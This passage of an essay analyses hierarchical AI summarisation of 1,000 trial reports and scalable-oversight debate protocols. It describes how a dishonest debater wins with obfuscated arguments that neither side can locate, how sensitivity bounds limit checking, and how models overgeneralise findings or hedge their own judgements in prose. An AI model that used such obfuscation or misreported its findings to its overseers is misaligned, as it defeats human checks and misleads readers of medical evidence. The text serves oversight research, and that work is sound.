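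Accuracy also rose, by up to 25 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and up to 11 percent on a set of math problems. When eight agents worked on MMLU, four groups of two were 17 percent more accurate than two groups of four and used 10 percent fewer tokens. Smaller groups may have preserved more variety among the answers.

The gain in accuracy may not carry over to weighing evidence. The GroupDebate agents all had the same question, and none held evidence that the others lacked. If a summary left out a good argument, another agent could think of it again. But if a summary leaves out that a trial recorded 12 strokes, agents that have not read the trial cannot work that out.

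The exchange could still be useful in the treatment tree. Debaters in ten clusters could swap verdicts, and each cluster could hold a second round before passing anything up. Debaters who learned from another cluster's verdict about strokes in patients over 75 could then check their own reports for patients of that age. This would raise the number of rounds from 111 to 211, and it would work only if the strokes appeared in the first verdict.

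### Distortion in one direction

If summaries overstate findings as often as they understate them, the errors partly cancel when a node combines many verdicts. Errors that lean the same way do not cancel, and they can add up if every level repeats them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found such a lean in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models. They looked for three ways of making a conclusion broader:

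- turning a result about particular people into a general statement, as in "the treatment shortens the illness";
- moving a result from the past tense to the present;
- turning a description into a recommendation.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. They rarely made conclusions too narrow. Given a plain request for a summary, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 out of 100 medical abstracts and narrowed those of three. In one trial, two doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses and the time limit.

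The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same medical articles. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds compared with a plain request. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero cut the odds by 76 percent.

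These figures probably overstate the harm to a reader. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "shortened" to "shortens" as broadening a claim, and did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated general statements of this kind more highly than laypeople did, which may help explain why models broaden claims.

Overgeneralising can also make a minority finding look weaker than it is. Suppose the nine trials that found a benefit enrolled only patients under 65. If the cluster's summary drops the age limit, the stroke trial looks like one exception among ten. If the summary keeps it, readers at the next level can see that the stroke trial is the only evidence about patients over 75.

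Models from late 2026 show a similar lean. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers that the models could not have seen, so the right answer was no. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it was right 98 percent of the time, but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers plainly said that no one had studied the question. Most of the others hedged, typically by saying that related papers had already done most of the research. Across 22 models that read the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and their prose.

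A written summary can therefore convey less than the yes-or-no judgment it is based on. Some information survived, since other AI systems that read the hedged answers usually still thought the question was open. But models also claimed 43 times that an existing paper nearly answered the question, and independent checks found 34 of those claims wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34.

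Zyskind assembled answers from parts, using a fixed template that put the model's separate judgement first and then what the closest paper left unanswered. This raised Astra's rate of plain answers from 8 to 95 percent. Asking models to begin with their judgement helped much less, because the sentences that followed blurred it. A node in the treatment tree could likewise answer a few set questions separately, such as whether any trial found serious harm and in whom, and a program could place those answers above the summary. But the experiment concerned gaps in the literature, and nobody has shown that the same template works for the effects of a treatment.

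### Minority findings and bland agreement

Researchers who use AI to combine public opinions face a similar problem. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss the Habermas Machine, a system that looks for common ground. One model drafts many group statements from people's written opinions. Another predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner. The participants then criticise that statement and the system revises it. In groups of up to five, people endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised ones gave minority views extra weight.

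Tessler and colleagues worry that optimising for endorsement with thousands of participants might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The more specific a statement is, the more people can find a reason to reject it. For the 1,000 reports, the equivalent bland statement would be "the treatment may help some patients", which hardly any trial contradicts.

Tessler and colleagues suggest two remedies from scalable oversight. One is to have AI systems criticise or debate a statement so that people can find its flaws. The other is to divide the task. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then merge the results in the same three levels as the treatment tree, and residents could inspect the statements at every level. They say this idea still needs testing. The final statement might still be bland,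 because each level would again favour whatever most of its members could accept.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested eighteen models on summarising 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, using a scoring model to rate from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each opinion. Opinions from people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on how AI changes life. In a control comparison, randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The bias therefore seems real but small, though the scoring model agreed only moderately with human ratings. In a separate test, overall quality rose as the input grew from 10 to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. Every summary was made in a single pass, however, and repeated merging might do more damage.

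Proportional weight is the wrong standard for the stroke trial, though it may be fair to people. One report in 1,000 would get a thousandth of the final summary, even if it were the only one to study patients over 75. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) criticises earlier systems for having no explicit way to decide how minority views should influence a summary. The designer of an evidence hierarchy could adopt an explicit rule, for instance that every report of serious harm is quoted verbatim to the final node. If 50 of the 1,000 reports described serious harm and each quotation took 40 tokens, the final node would have 2,000 extra tokens to read. With 100,000 reports and the same share describing serious harm, it would have 200,000, and the designer would need a stricter rule.

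People can also help to correct a summary of their own opinions by objecting when their views are missing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critics who argue that endorsement is not enough, and that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. A hierarchy that summarizes trial reports has no such participants, so it would need an opponent to compare each verdict with the results below it and look for omissions.

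## How much one wrong finding can change the conclusion

An opponent who catches a misreported trial has shown that one result is wrong, but the conclusion may still hold. Suppose the final node combines ten verdicts, all of them yes. If the node takes a majority vote, correcting one verdict to no doesn't change the conclusion, but if it requires all ten to be yes, the same correction overturns it. A node's sensitivity is how easily a few wrong results below it can change its verdict. It depends on the aggregation rule and on how the results came out.

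| Rule for ten results | Results | Wrong results needed to overturn the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All must be yes | 10 yes | 1 |
| At least six must be yes | 10 yes | 5 |
| At least six must be yes | 7 yes, 3 no | 2 |
| At least six must be yes | 6 yes, 4 no | 1 |
| At least one must be yes | 5 yes, 5 no | 5 |
| At least one must be yes | 10 no | 1 |

Claims of safety are usually very sensitive to a single wrong finding. "No report describes a death caused by the treatment" must hold for all 1,000 reports, so one overlooked death makes it false. A claim that most trials found a benefit can still be correct even if many reports were misread, unless the trials are almost evenly split.

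Sensitivity also determines how much a judge has to check. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if a result depends on every answer being correct, a checker has to verify every answer. They add that people make mistakes, so a conclusion that would be reversed if a few human answers were different means little anyway.

### Errors that neither debater can find

A clever opponent can't always remove the need for so much checking, because even they may be unable to find the error. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after having people debate physics questions in front of judges. The judges had to pass a short reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong. New rules stopped several ways of cheating, such as changing the meaning of a vague statement halfway through. But dishonest debaters could still win with what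 Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can find the wrong step.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. A quick test proves that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and supports this with two sub-claims, that it has no factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. At least one sub-claim must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could factor the number. They can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about their proof that the test works.

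Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, then claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. The first claim is wrong if *A* is false, and the second is wrong if *A* is true. For the treatment, *A* might be "the laboratory's blood tests were accurate", and the second claim would be "if the blood tests were accurate, the treatment works". The debater then splits both claims again. With suitable statements, ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. A judge who checks any one of them will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

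Something similar can happen without a deliberate trick. Suppose the 1,000 reports describe 60,000 patients, but the hospitals treated only 55,000 people with the illness. Some reports must have invented patients or counted them twice. If the conclusion depends on every report being sound, both debaters know that it fails, but perhaps neither can name a bad report.

An honest argument can look just like a dishonest one to the judge, because it may also be long and one error in it might also be fatal. In one of the honest physics arguments, less than half of the tree had about 30 nodes. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would reveal its flaws, so the argument must either be small or be so robust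 that only many flaws could make it wrong.

It is unclear how often this would happen with AI debaters. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they studied, but they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes later said that the recipe might not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters might have done better with arguments that drew on more independent evidence.

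One remedy is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023. One debater writes out every step of the argument, and the other may dispute any of them. In one example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It estimates a 75 percent probability that a person would see a clear flaw in a certain study. If the opponent disputes this, human raters examine the study, and the model wins if about three quarters of them see a flaw. The protocol also limits how sensitive the conclusion can be to the human answers. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer may change by at most *K*ε. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*². The method works only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

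### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the opponent win without finding the flaw. One AI, the prover, defends a conclusion. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover states a conclusion, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
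2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the conclusion into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A program draws one combination at random from those probabilities and applies the aggregation rule. On average, the result is the probability that the estimator's new figures imply for the conclusion.
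5. If the new figures differ from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains on average. If they differ in the other direction, the prover loses.
6. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that sub-claim in place of the conclusion.
7. At the bottom, the human judge decides whether the last claim is true, and the players settle up on the gap between that answer and the estimator's probability.

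Suppose the estimator first gives the conclusion a 90 percent chance of being true, but its figures for the sub-claims imply only 60 percent. A prover who said "too high" gains 0.3 times the stake on average, and one who said "too low" loses the same amount. The stakes rise at each level, so an honest prover who exposes a false probability near the bottom recovers any earlier losses.

The prover now gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument. Suppose a conclusion needs ten sub-claims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can treat each sub-claim as equally likely to be the false one, giving each a 90 percent chance of being true and the conclusion a zero percent chance. If the prover picks a true sub-claim, the estimator's figure is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks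 to about one point.

However, a dishonest estimator can use the same figures against an honest prover. If all ten sub-claims are true, the estimator can say that one of them is false but nobody knows which. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each sub-claim. To prevent this, the honest prover needs a stable argument. An aggregation rule is ρ-stable at a node if, for every ε, the verdict has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, however the errors coincide. If two thirds of all studies favour a drug and a majority decides, ρ is again 4. To deny this majority outright, an estimator would have to be off by at least 25 percentage points on some study, an error large enough for the prover to challenge.

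The protocol therefore rejects some true conclusions. Even without stability, an estimator with suitable probabilities can defeat a dishonest prover, so the protocol errs on the side of caution. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a prover may know the right answer and have only an unstable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They ask whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. Barnes replied to them that the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 report, because it excludes any argument in which every step has to be right.

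The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. It assumes that the estimator adapts to a prover with a fixed strategy. Irving said in the same discussion that the estimator's knowledge must roughly match the prover's, which may not be the case if the prover is a much stronger model. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q) for *q* sub-claims, or about a billion for clusters of ten. The proof builds the estimator's strategy with a procedure that needs the right answers, so training would have to find such a strategy some other way. Later co-authors found and corrected an error in how the first version of the proof defined stability.

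*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) appears to be the only published attempt to train models this way. Guan and Hou used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Sarthi and colleagues used for RAPTOR. The smallest estimator stayed at about 60 percent accuracy, and the provers' rewards mostly stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the sub-claims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's outputs were close to 50 percent at every level. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, and say that small scale is not the whole explanation. Their results cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from that of scale, because the models could barely carry out the steps. The debates were also shallow, and the experiment did not test obfuscation.

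### Giving the opponent a right to object

The random sampling described earlier, for an opponent who doesn't know where the mistake is, comes from a protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026. The protocol is simpler than prover-estimator debate and handles the same class of problems. The opponent only needs to understand how the argument fits together. Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregation rule, a depth *d* and a limit ρ on sensitivity. At each level:

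1. The proposer splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers yes or no to each. If the aggregation rule applied to these answers does not give the claim's stated answer, the proposer loses.
2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the rule is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the opponent objects and the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise the opponent picks one sub-claim at random, with higher probabilities for those that matter more to the result. This becomes the current claim at the next level.

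After *d* levels, the judge answers the final claim, which is a leaf. The proposer wins if the judge's answer matches the proposer's and loses otherwise.

An honest proposer always wins if it can answer every sub-claim and its argument stays under the limit. The opponent also does best by following the rules, whatever the proposer does. This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for each individual question and does not require one player to adapt to the other's strategy.

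The right to object also helps against the manipulated clusters described earlier, in which someone arranges 216 favourable reports so that six out of ten results are yes at every node that counts. Each of those nodes has a sensitivity of 6, so with a limit of 4 the proposer would lose at the final node, before anyone read a report.

But the same right rules out some true claims. A proposer cannot defend "no report describes a death caused by the treatment" in clusters of ten, because each node has a sensitivity of 10. An opponent who knows of such a report can still produce it. If none exists, random sampling cannot give the judge much assurance, and someone or something has to read all 1,000 reports.

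### Calculating sensitivity

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Let *f* be the aggregation rule and *z* the list of answers the proposer gives. A sensitive block is any set *B* of sub-claims such that reversing all the answers in *B* changes the result of *f*. If seven out of ten answers are yes and six are needed, any two of the seven form a sensitive block. The fractional block sensitivity of *f* at *z* is the solution of a linear program, which is a problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under simple constraints:

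maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks *B*,

where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim *i*, the weights w_B of all blocks that contain *i* add up to at most 1.

The sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks, counting fractions of blocks, that fit together without using any sub-claim more than once in total. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims in which errors would change the verdict. If small sets of errors can change it, many blocks fit and the sensitivity is high.

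Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same solution. Here the dual is:

minimise Σ t_i over all sub-claims *i*,

where every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block *B*, the weights t_i of the sub-claims in *B* add up to at least 1.

The dual assigns each sub-claim *i* a weight t_i, so that the weights of any set of sub-claims whose errors could together change the verdict add up to at least 1. The opponent uses these weights to pick a sub-claim, choosing *i* with probability t_i divided by the sum of all the weights.

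The weights can differ. Suppose a conclusion requires that one large trial and at least five of nine small trials show a benefit, and the proposer says that all ten do. If the proposer is wrong about the large trial, the conclusion fails, so that trial has a weight of 1. The proposer would have to be wrong about five small trials for the conclusion to fail, so each has a weight of 1/5. The weights add up to 1 + 9/5 = 2.8, so the opponent picks the large trial 36 percent of the time and each small one about 7 percent of the time.

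To see why this catches false conclusions, suppose the proposer's current claim is false but passes both checks. Let *B* be the set of sub-claims the proposer answered wrongly. The rule gives the false result with the proposer's answers and would give the true one with the right answers. Reversing the answers in *B* therefore changes the result, which makes *B* a sensitive block. Its weights add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ, so the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a sub-claim in *B*, even without knowing which answers are wrong.

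If that happens, the proposer has to defend another false claim at the next level, and the same reasoning applies. The chance of staying on false claims through *d* levels is at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d).

At the bottom of the tree, the judge sees a leaf that the proposer answered wrongly, and the proposer loses. If sensitivity differs between levels, the chance of this happening is at least one divided by the product of the sensitivities.

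### The example of 99 papers

Li and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a claim that is true if at least 50 of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the proposer says that 66 do, at least 17 of those answers must be wrong for the claim to be false, because that would leave only 49 papers. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, and the others get none. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. If the proposer says that only 50 do, one wrong answer is enough for the claim to be false, and the sensitivity is 50.

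The table also includes a hypothetical tree in which each of the 99 papers' claims splits into 99 more, and each of those into another 99. That tree has three levels of nodes and 99³ = 970,299 leaves. The last column gives the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of catching a false conclusion in the worst case.

| Sub-claims said to be true at each node | Wrong answers needed | Sensitivity | Lowest chance of picking one at a single level | Runs needed with three levels |
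|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 50.5% | 22 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.88 | 25.8% | 174 |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 9.17 | 10.9% | about 2,300 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | 2% | about 374,000 |

With the rounded value of 4, the chance per run is the 1 in 64 given earlier, and the number of runs is 191. The judge answers one question per run, so it makes 191 judgements instead of 970,299. Most of this reduction disappears if the sub-claims are nearly evenly split.

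The saving is less impressive with only 1,000 reports. The next table shows the same calculation for the treatment tree, where six yeses out of ten make a majority.

| Yeses at each node | Sensitivity | Chance of catching a false conclusion in ten runs | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 2 | 74% | 23 |
| 8 of 10 | 2.67 | 42% | 56 |
| 7 of 10 | 3.5 | 21% | 127 |
| 6 of 10 | 6 | 5% | 646 |

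An official with time to read ten reports could rely on this method if the evidence were close to unanimous. With seven yeses at each node, the official would probably miss a false conclusion in the worst case. With six, the method would have little or no advantage over reading all 1,000 reports.

A judge can also estimate a single majority vote without the AI systems. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), which tests a related protocol on majority votes over parts of an image, notes that a checker could estimate such a vote by sampling about as many items as the protocol requires. The judge needs a protocol when the rule involves more than counting, or when the choice of later questions depends on earlier answers.

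Chen and colleagues show that in some cases one AI is enough, which avoids having to assume that two debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, and one of their protocols needs a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε. However, Li and colleagues note that this definition counts every answer equally, while their own weights can differ between answers. In the tree with 66 yeses out of 99 at every node, as few as 4,913 wrong leaves could make the conclusion false. With those leaves wrong, a leaf chosen uniformly at random would be wrong 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent for one chosen by weighted sampling.

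### Why a better protocol would need more than questions

The lower bound that Li and colleagues prove, mentioned earlier, has an exact form. Suppose every node has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and a checker who can only ask for individual human judgements must give the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the conclusion is true or false. The checker then needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

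judgements. With ρ = 4, three levels and 95 percent reliability, that is 0.9 × 64, or 58 judgements. The protocol uses 191, so at most a factor of about three is left to gain.

The proof depends on how a checker divides its questions among the leaves when all the proposer's answers are right. At the top node, some sensitive block receives, on average, at most 1/ρ of the questions. Each branch in that block has its own sensitive block that receives at most 1/ρ of that branch's share, and this repeats at every level down the tree. The leaves reached this way receive at most 1/ρ^d of the questions on average, but changing all their answers would reverse the conclusion. A checker that asks *m* questions therefore has at most an *m*/ρ^d chance of asking about any of these leaves. If it asks about none of them, it cannot tell the true conclusion from the false one.

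The bound holds even when the checker has every advantage, including a view of the whole tree and an honest opponent. But it applies to the total number of judgements made by the opponent and the judge. An AI opponent that has already assessed all 1,000 reports has used 1,000 judgements by this count, and may then be able to direct the official straight to a mistake. The bound therefore limits oversight mainly when the opponent can't assess the leaves itself, because there are too many or they are too hard to assess.

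Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might get around the bound if it used more of what the opponent knows, or if it could use human judgement for more than answering single questions. In computer science, checkers can do much more when they can inspect the program they are checking, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement in the same way.

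### Premises that real evidence may not meet

Li and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, and the proofs rest on assumptions that a medical literature only partly meets. One is that the judge is always right about a leaf, although judges in published experiments often are not. Even occasional random errors make dishonesty much harder to detect. If the judge is wrong about one leaf in 20, an honest proposer loses 5 percent of runs, and a dishonest one may lose only 6.4 percent. Even if the judge's error rate is known, telling the two apart with 95 percent reliability takes nearly 3,000 runs instead of 191. Chen and colleagues suggest rewording the question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, which would reduce random errors but not errors that everyone makes.

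Everyone must also agree on the aggregation rule in advance. In the earlier cluster of seven small trials and three large ones, a majority vote and a vote weighted by patients could give opposite answers. An opponent cannot calculate a rule's sensitivity while the rule is in dispute. If a language model reads ten verdicts and writes a summary, there is no formula to put into the linear program. A designer could instead change some of the verdicts and rerun the model to see whether its answer changes, but ten yes-or-no verdicts have 1,024 combinations to try at each node, and the model may not answer consistently. This premise is easiest to meet if the designer fixes a simple rule and uses language models only to assess the reports.

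Trial results fit poorly into the required yes-or-no answers. A trial may find that the treatment shortens an illness by half a day, give or take a day. Calling this a yes or a no discards the uncertainty, and a tiny change in the result could reverse the answer. Errors also differ in size when a node averages numbers. If nine trials find no benefit and the tenth reports a benefit of 10 days, a misprint for 1.0, the average is one day instead of a tenth of a day. Fractional block sensitivity accounts for which answers are wrong but not for how large the errors are. Bowkis and colleagues make the related objection that subtasks often produce correlated probabilities, which existing protocols do not combine properly.

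Only the lower bound assumes that every leaf contains a different question. Real reports often share patients, laboratories or methods, so this assumption fails too, but its failure can help the judge. If every leaf contained the same question, a single answer would settle the whole tree. In the treatment example, 30 laboratory studies depend on one blood-test kit, and the judge could learn more from testing that kit once than from reading all 30 reports.

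## How mistakes grow or shrink from level to level

A dishonest proposer can put its errors where they do the most damage. Honest misreadings occur more or less at random, and an upward pass may correct many of them without anyone noticing. How many it corrects depends on the aggregation rule, the size of the clusters and how often the nodes make mistakes. The simplest calculations assume that errors are independent, so that one wrong result does not make another more likely, but this assumption fails when reports rely on the same faulty blood test.

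### Votes and unanimous conclusions

Suppose the treatment either works or doesn't. Each reading of a report gives a yes or a no, and each is wrong with probability *e*. A node that takes the majority of three readings is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three are, which has probability e³. The node's error rate is therefore

e′ = 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

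The next level applies the same formula to e′. An error rate of 10 percent falls to 2.8 percent after one level and 0.23 percent after two. If readings are wrong more often than right, the vote raises the error rate, for example from 60 percent to 65 percent after one level.

A conclusion that needs all ten results in a cluster to be right behaves very differently. The chance that at least one is wrong is

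e′ = 1 − (1 − e)¹⁰,

so an error rate of 1 percent becomes 9.6 percent, then 63 percent, then nearly 100 percent. "No report describes a death caused by the treatment" is a conclusion of this kind. If the AI wrongly sees such a death in one report out of 100, a tree over 1,000 harmless reports will almost certainly announce one. Missed deaths do not pile up in the same way. If one report does describe a death, the tree misses it only if the AI misreads that report, which is still a 1 percent chance at the top. False alarms are also fairly cheap to correct, since each leads back to a report that someone can read.

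### Nodes that make mistakes

So far only the readings have been wrong, and every node has counted perfectly. Now suppose a node reports the opposite of the majority with probability *p*. Its verdict is wrong if the majority was wrong and the node reported it faithfully, or if the majority was right and the node got it wrong. Adding the two cases gives

e′ = p + (1 − 2p)(3e² − 2e³).

John von Neumann used this formula in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956) to study how a machine could compute reliably with unreliable parts. The table starts with readings that are wrong 10 percent of the time.

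| Level | Nodes never err | Nodes err 5% of the time | Nodes err 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings of reports | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 0.23% | 6.5% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 6.1% | 30.9% |
| After many levels | 0% | 5.9% | 50% |

The error rate settles where e′ equals *e*, which is at

½ × (1 − √((1 − 6p)/(1 − 2p))).

When *p* is 1/6 or more, the number under the root is zero or negative, and the error rate can settle only at 50 percent. The final verdict is then as likely to be wrong as right, whatever the reports found, which von Neumann calls "total irrelevance". Each extra level brings the tree closer to this state.

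A tree can be no more reliable than its final node. Even if all the earlier verdicts are right, a final node that errs 5 percent of the time gives the wrong conclusion 5 percent of the time, and adding reports doesn't lower that rate. Von Neumann's solution was to carry each message on a bundle of lines and take the state of most of the lines as the message. In the treatment tree, the designer could run the final round three times and have a program take the majority verdict. If the three runs erred independently, this would cut the error rate from 5 percent to 0.7 percent and add two rounds to the original 111.

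Larger clusters also help. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, works out the threshold for a majority of any odd number of inputs. It is about 30 percent for nine inputs, compared with 17 percent for three. A majority of ten with ties broken by a coin toss has the same error rate as a majority of nine, so its threshold is the same. In clusters of ten, nodes that err 20 percent of the time would settle at an error rate of about 22 percent instead of 50, and nodes that err 5 percent of the time would settle almost exactly at 5 percent. This assumes that a node judges ten inputs as reliably as three.

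Repeated voting is a favourable case, because all the inputs answer the same question and ought to agree. A node might instead combine verdicts on benefits, side effects and cost. An error in any of the three may spoil the result, and von Neumann's upper bound on such a node's error rate is p + 3e. With 5 percent node errors and 6 percent input errors, the bound is 23 percent after one level. His design for arbitrary computations needed parts that fail less than 0.73 percent of the time, and it roughly tripled the number of parts for each additional step. He did not regard 0.73 percent as a fundamental limit, and *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) credits several later researchers with tightening his results.

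Sun's essay also explains an earlier result by William Evans and Leonard Schulman that applies to any aggregation rule. A node that errs with probability *p* passes on at most a share c = (1 − 2p)² of the information it has about any one input, or 81 percent when *p* is 5 percent. Extra paths to the top can make up for the loss, but they require more levels. If a tree with *k* inputs per node must give the right answer for every possible combination of *n* findings, its depth must be at least

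log(nΔ) / log(ck),

where Δ is 1 for a perfectly reliable answer and 0 for a coin toss. With 1,000 findings, ten inputs per node, 5 percent node errors and a final error of at most 6 percent, Δ is 0.67 and the minimum is 3.1 levels. The three-level tree therefore can't be that reliable in every case. It would fail on close splits, where one report decides the outcome.

### What a yes or no costs

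Engineers met the same problem in sensor networks. Sending all of a sensor's data to a distant base uses a lot of energy, so sensors may instead send a yes or no to a nearby relay, which combines several messages into one and passes it on. Sensors and relays connected this way form a relay tree. *Error Probability Bounds for Balanced Binary Relay Trees* (Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2011) analyses the case where each relay has only two inputs.

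Two inputs have no majority when they disagree. The relay can say yes if either input does, which reduces missed detections but adds false alarms, or say yes only if both do, which has the opposite effect. It uses whichever rule gives the smaller total error. Let α be the false-alarm rate and β the rate of missed detections. Then

- if α ≤ β, the new rates are 1 − (1 − α)² and β²;
- if α > β, they are α² and 1 − (1 − β)².

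Suppose both rates start at 10 percent. After one level they are 19 and 1 percent, so their average is still 10 percent. After two levels they are 3.6 and 2.0 percent, and after four they are 0.26 and 0.16 percent.

In general it takes two levels to do what one would ideally do, and the paper turns this into bounds on the whole tree. Let *L* be the sum of the two error rates at the sensors and *P* the sum at the top. If the number of levels is even and the two starting rates are not too far apart, then for *N* sensors

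√N · log₂(1/L) − log₂√N ≤ log₂(1/P) ≤ √N · log₂(1/L).

With 16 sensors and L = 20 percent, *P* must lie between 0.16 and 0.64 percent, and it is 0.42 percent in the example above. In a two-input relay tree, log(1/P) grows with the square root of *N*, whereas it grows in proportion to *N* when all sensors report directly to one place. To go from one error in a thousand to one in a million, a direct network therefore needs about twice as many sensors, and a relay tree needs about four times as many.

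Relays that sometimes send nothing may do less harm than relays that send wrong answers. *Detection Performance in Balanced Binary Relay Trees with Node and Link Failures* (2012) gives a condition under which the error falls at the same rate as in a tree without failures.

Clusters of ten lose less accuracy than pairs. *Learning in Hierarchical Social Networks* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2012) shows that with majority votes and ties broken at random, log(1/P) grows as *N* raised to the power log₁₀(5), or about 0.70. The 5 is the number of wrong inputs out of ten needed to produce a tie. As few as 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 wrong readings can therefore tip the treatment tree, if they fall in the right places and the ties break the wrong way. Tipping a single vote over all 1,000 readings takes at least 500.

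The next table applies this to very poor readings, each wrong 40 percent of the time, with nodes that count perfectly.

| How nodes treat a 5–5 tie | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 26.7% | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Counts as no, and the treatment works | 36.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| Counts as no, and the treatment doesn't work | 16.6% | 0.2% | almost 0% |

A single vote over all the readings would be wrong about once in ten billion times, compared with once in 10,000 for the tree with coin tosses. But the treatment of ties matters far more here than the loss from using a tree. Requiring at least six yes votes for a majority would make the tree miss a working treatment about one time in eight. Zhang, Chong and colleagues show that counting ties as yes on one level and as no on the next raises the 5 in the formula to √(10 × 12)/2, or 5.48. No combination of rules can raise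 it above 5.5 as long as each node sends only a yes or a no.

Longer messages remove the limit, and the same paper calculates how much is gained as they get longer. For a simple count, the messages can still be fairly short. If each node passes up "seven yes, three no" and the next node adds the numbers, the top receives the exact total for all 1,000 readings. That total fits in ten bits, far less than a 300-token verdict, so a system that has already read 1,000 reports has little reason to discard it.

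If a tree's readings are wrong 40 percent of the time, a conclusion that is wrong only once in 10,000 times is implausibly accurate. With 1,000 independent readings, almost any sensible rule gives the right answer, so if a real tree performs much worse, the likely causes are mistakes by the nodes near the top and errors that many readings share.

### Errors in working agent systems

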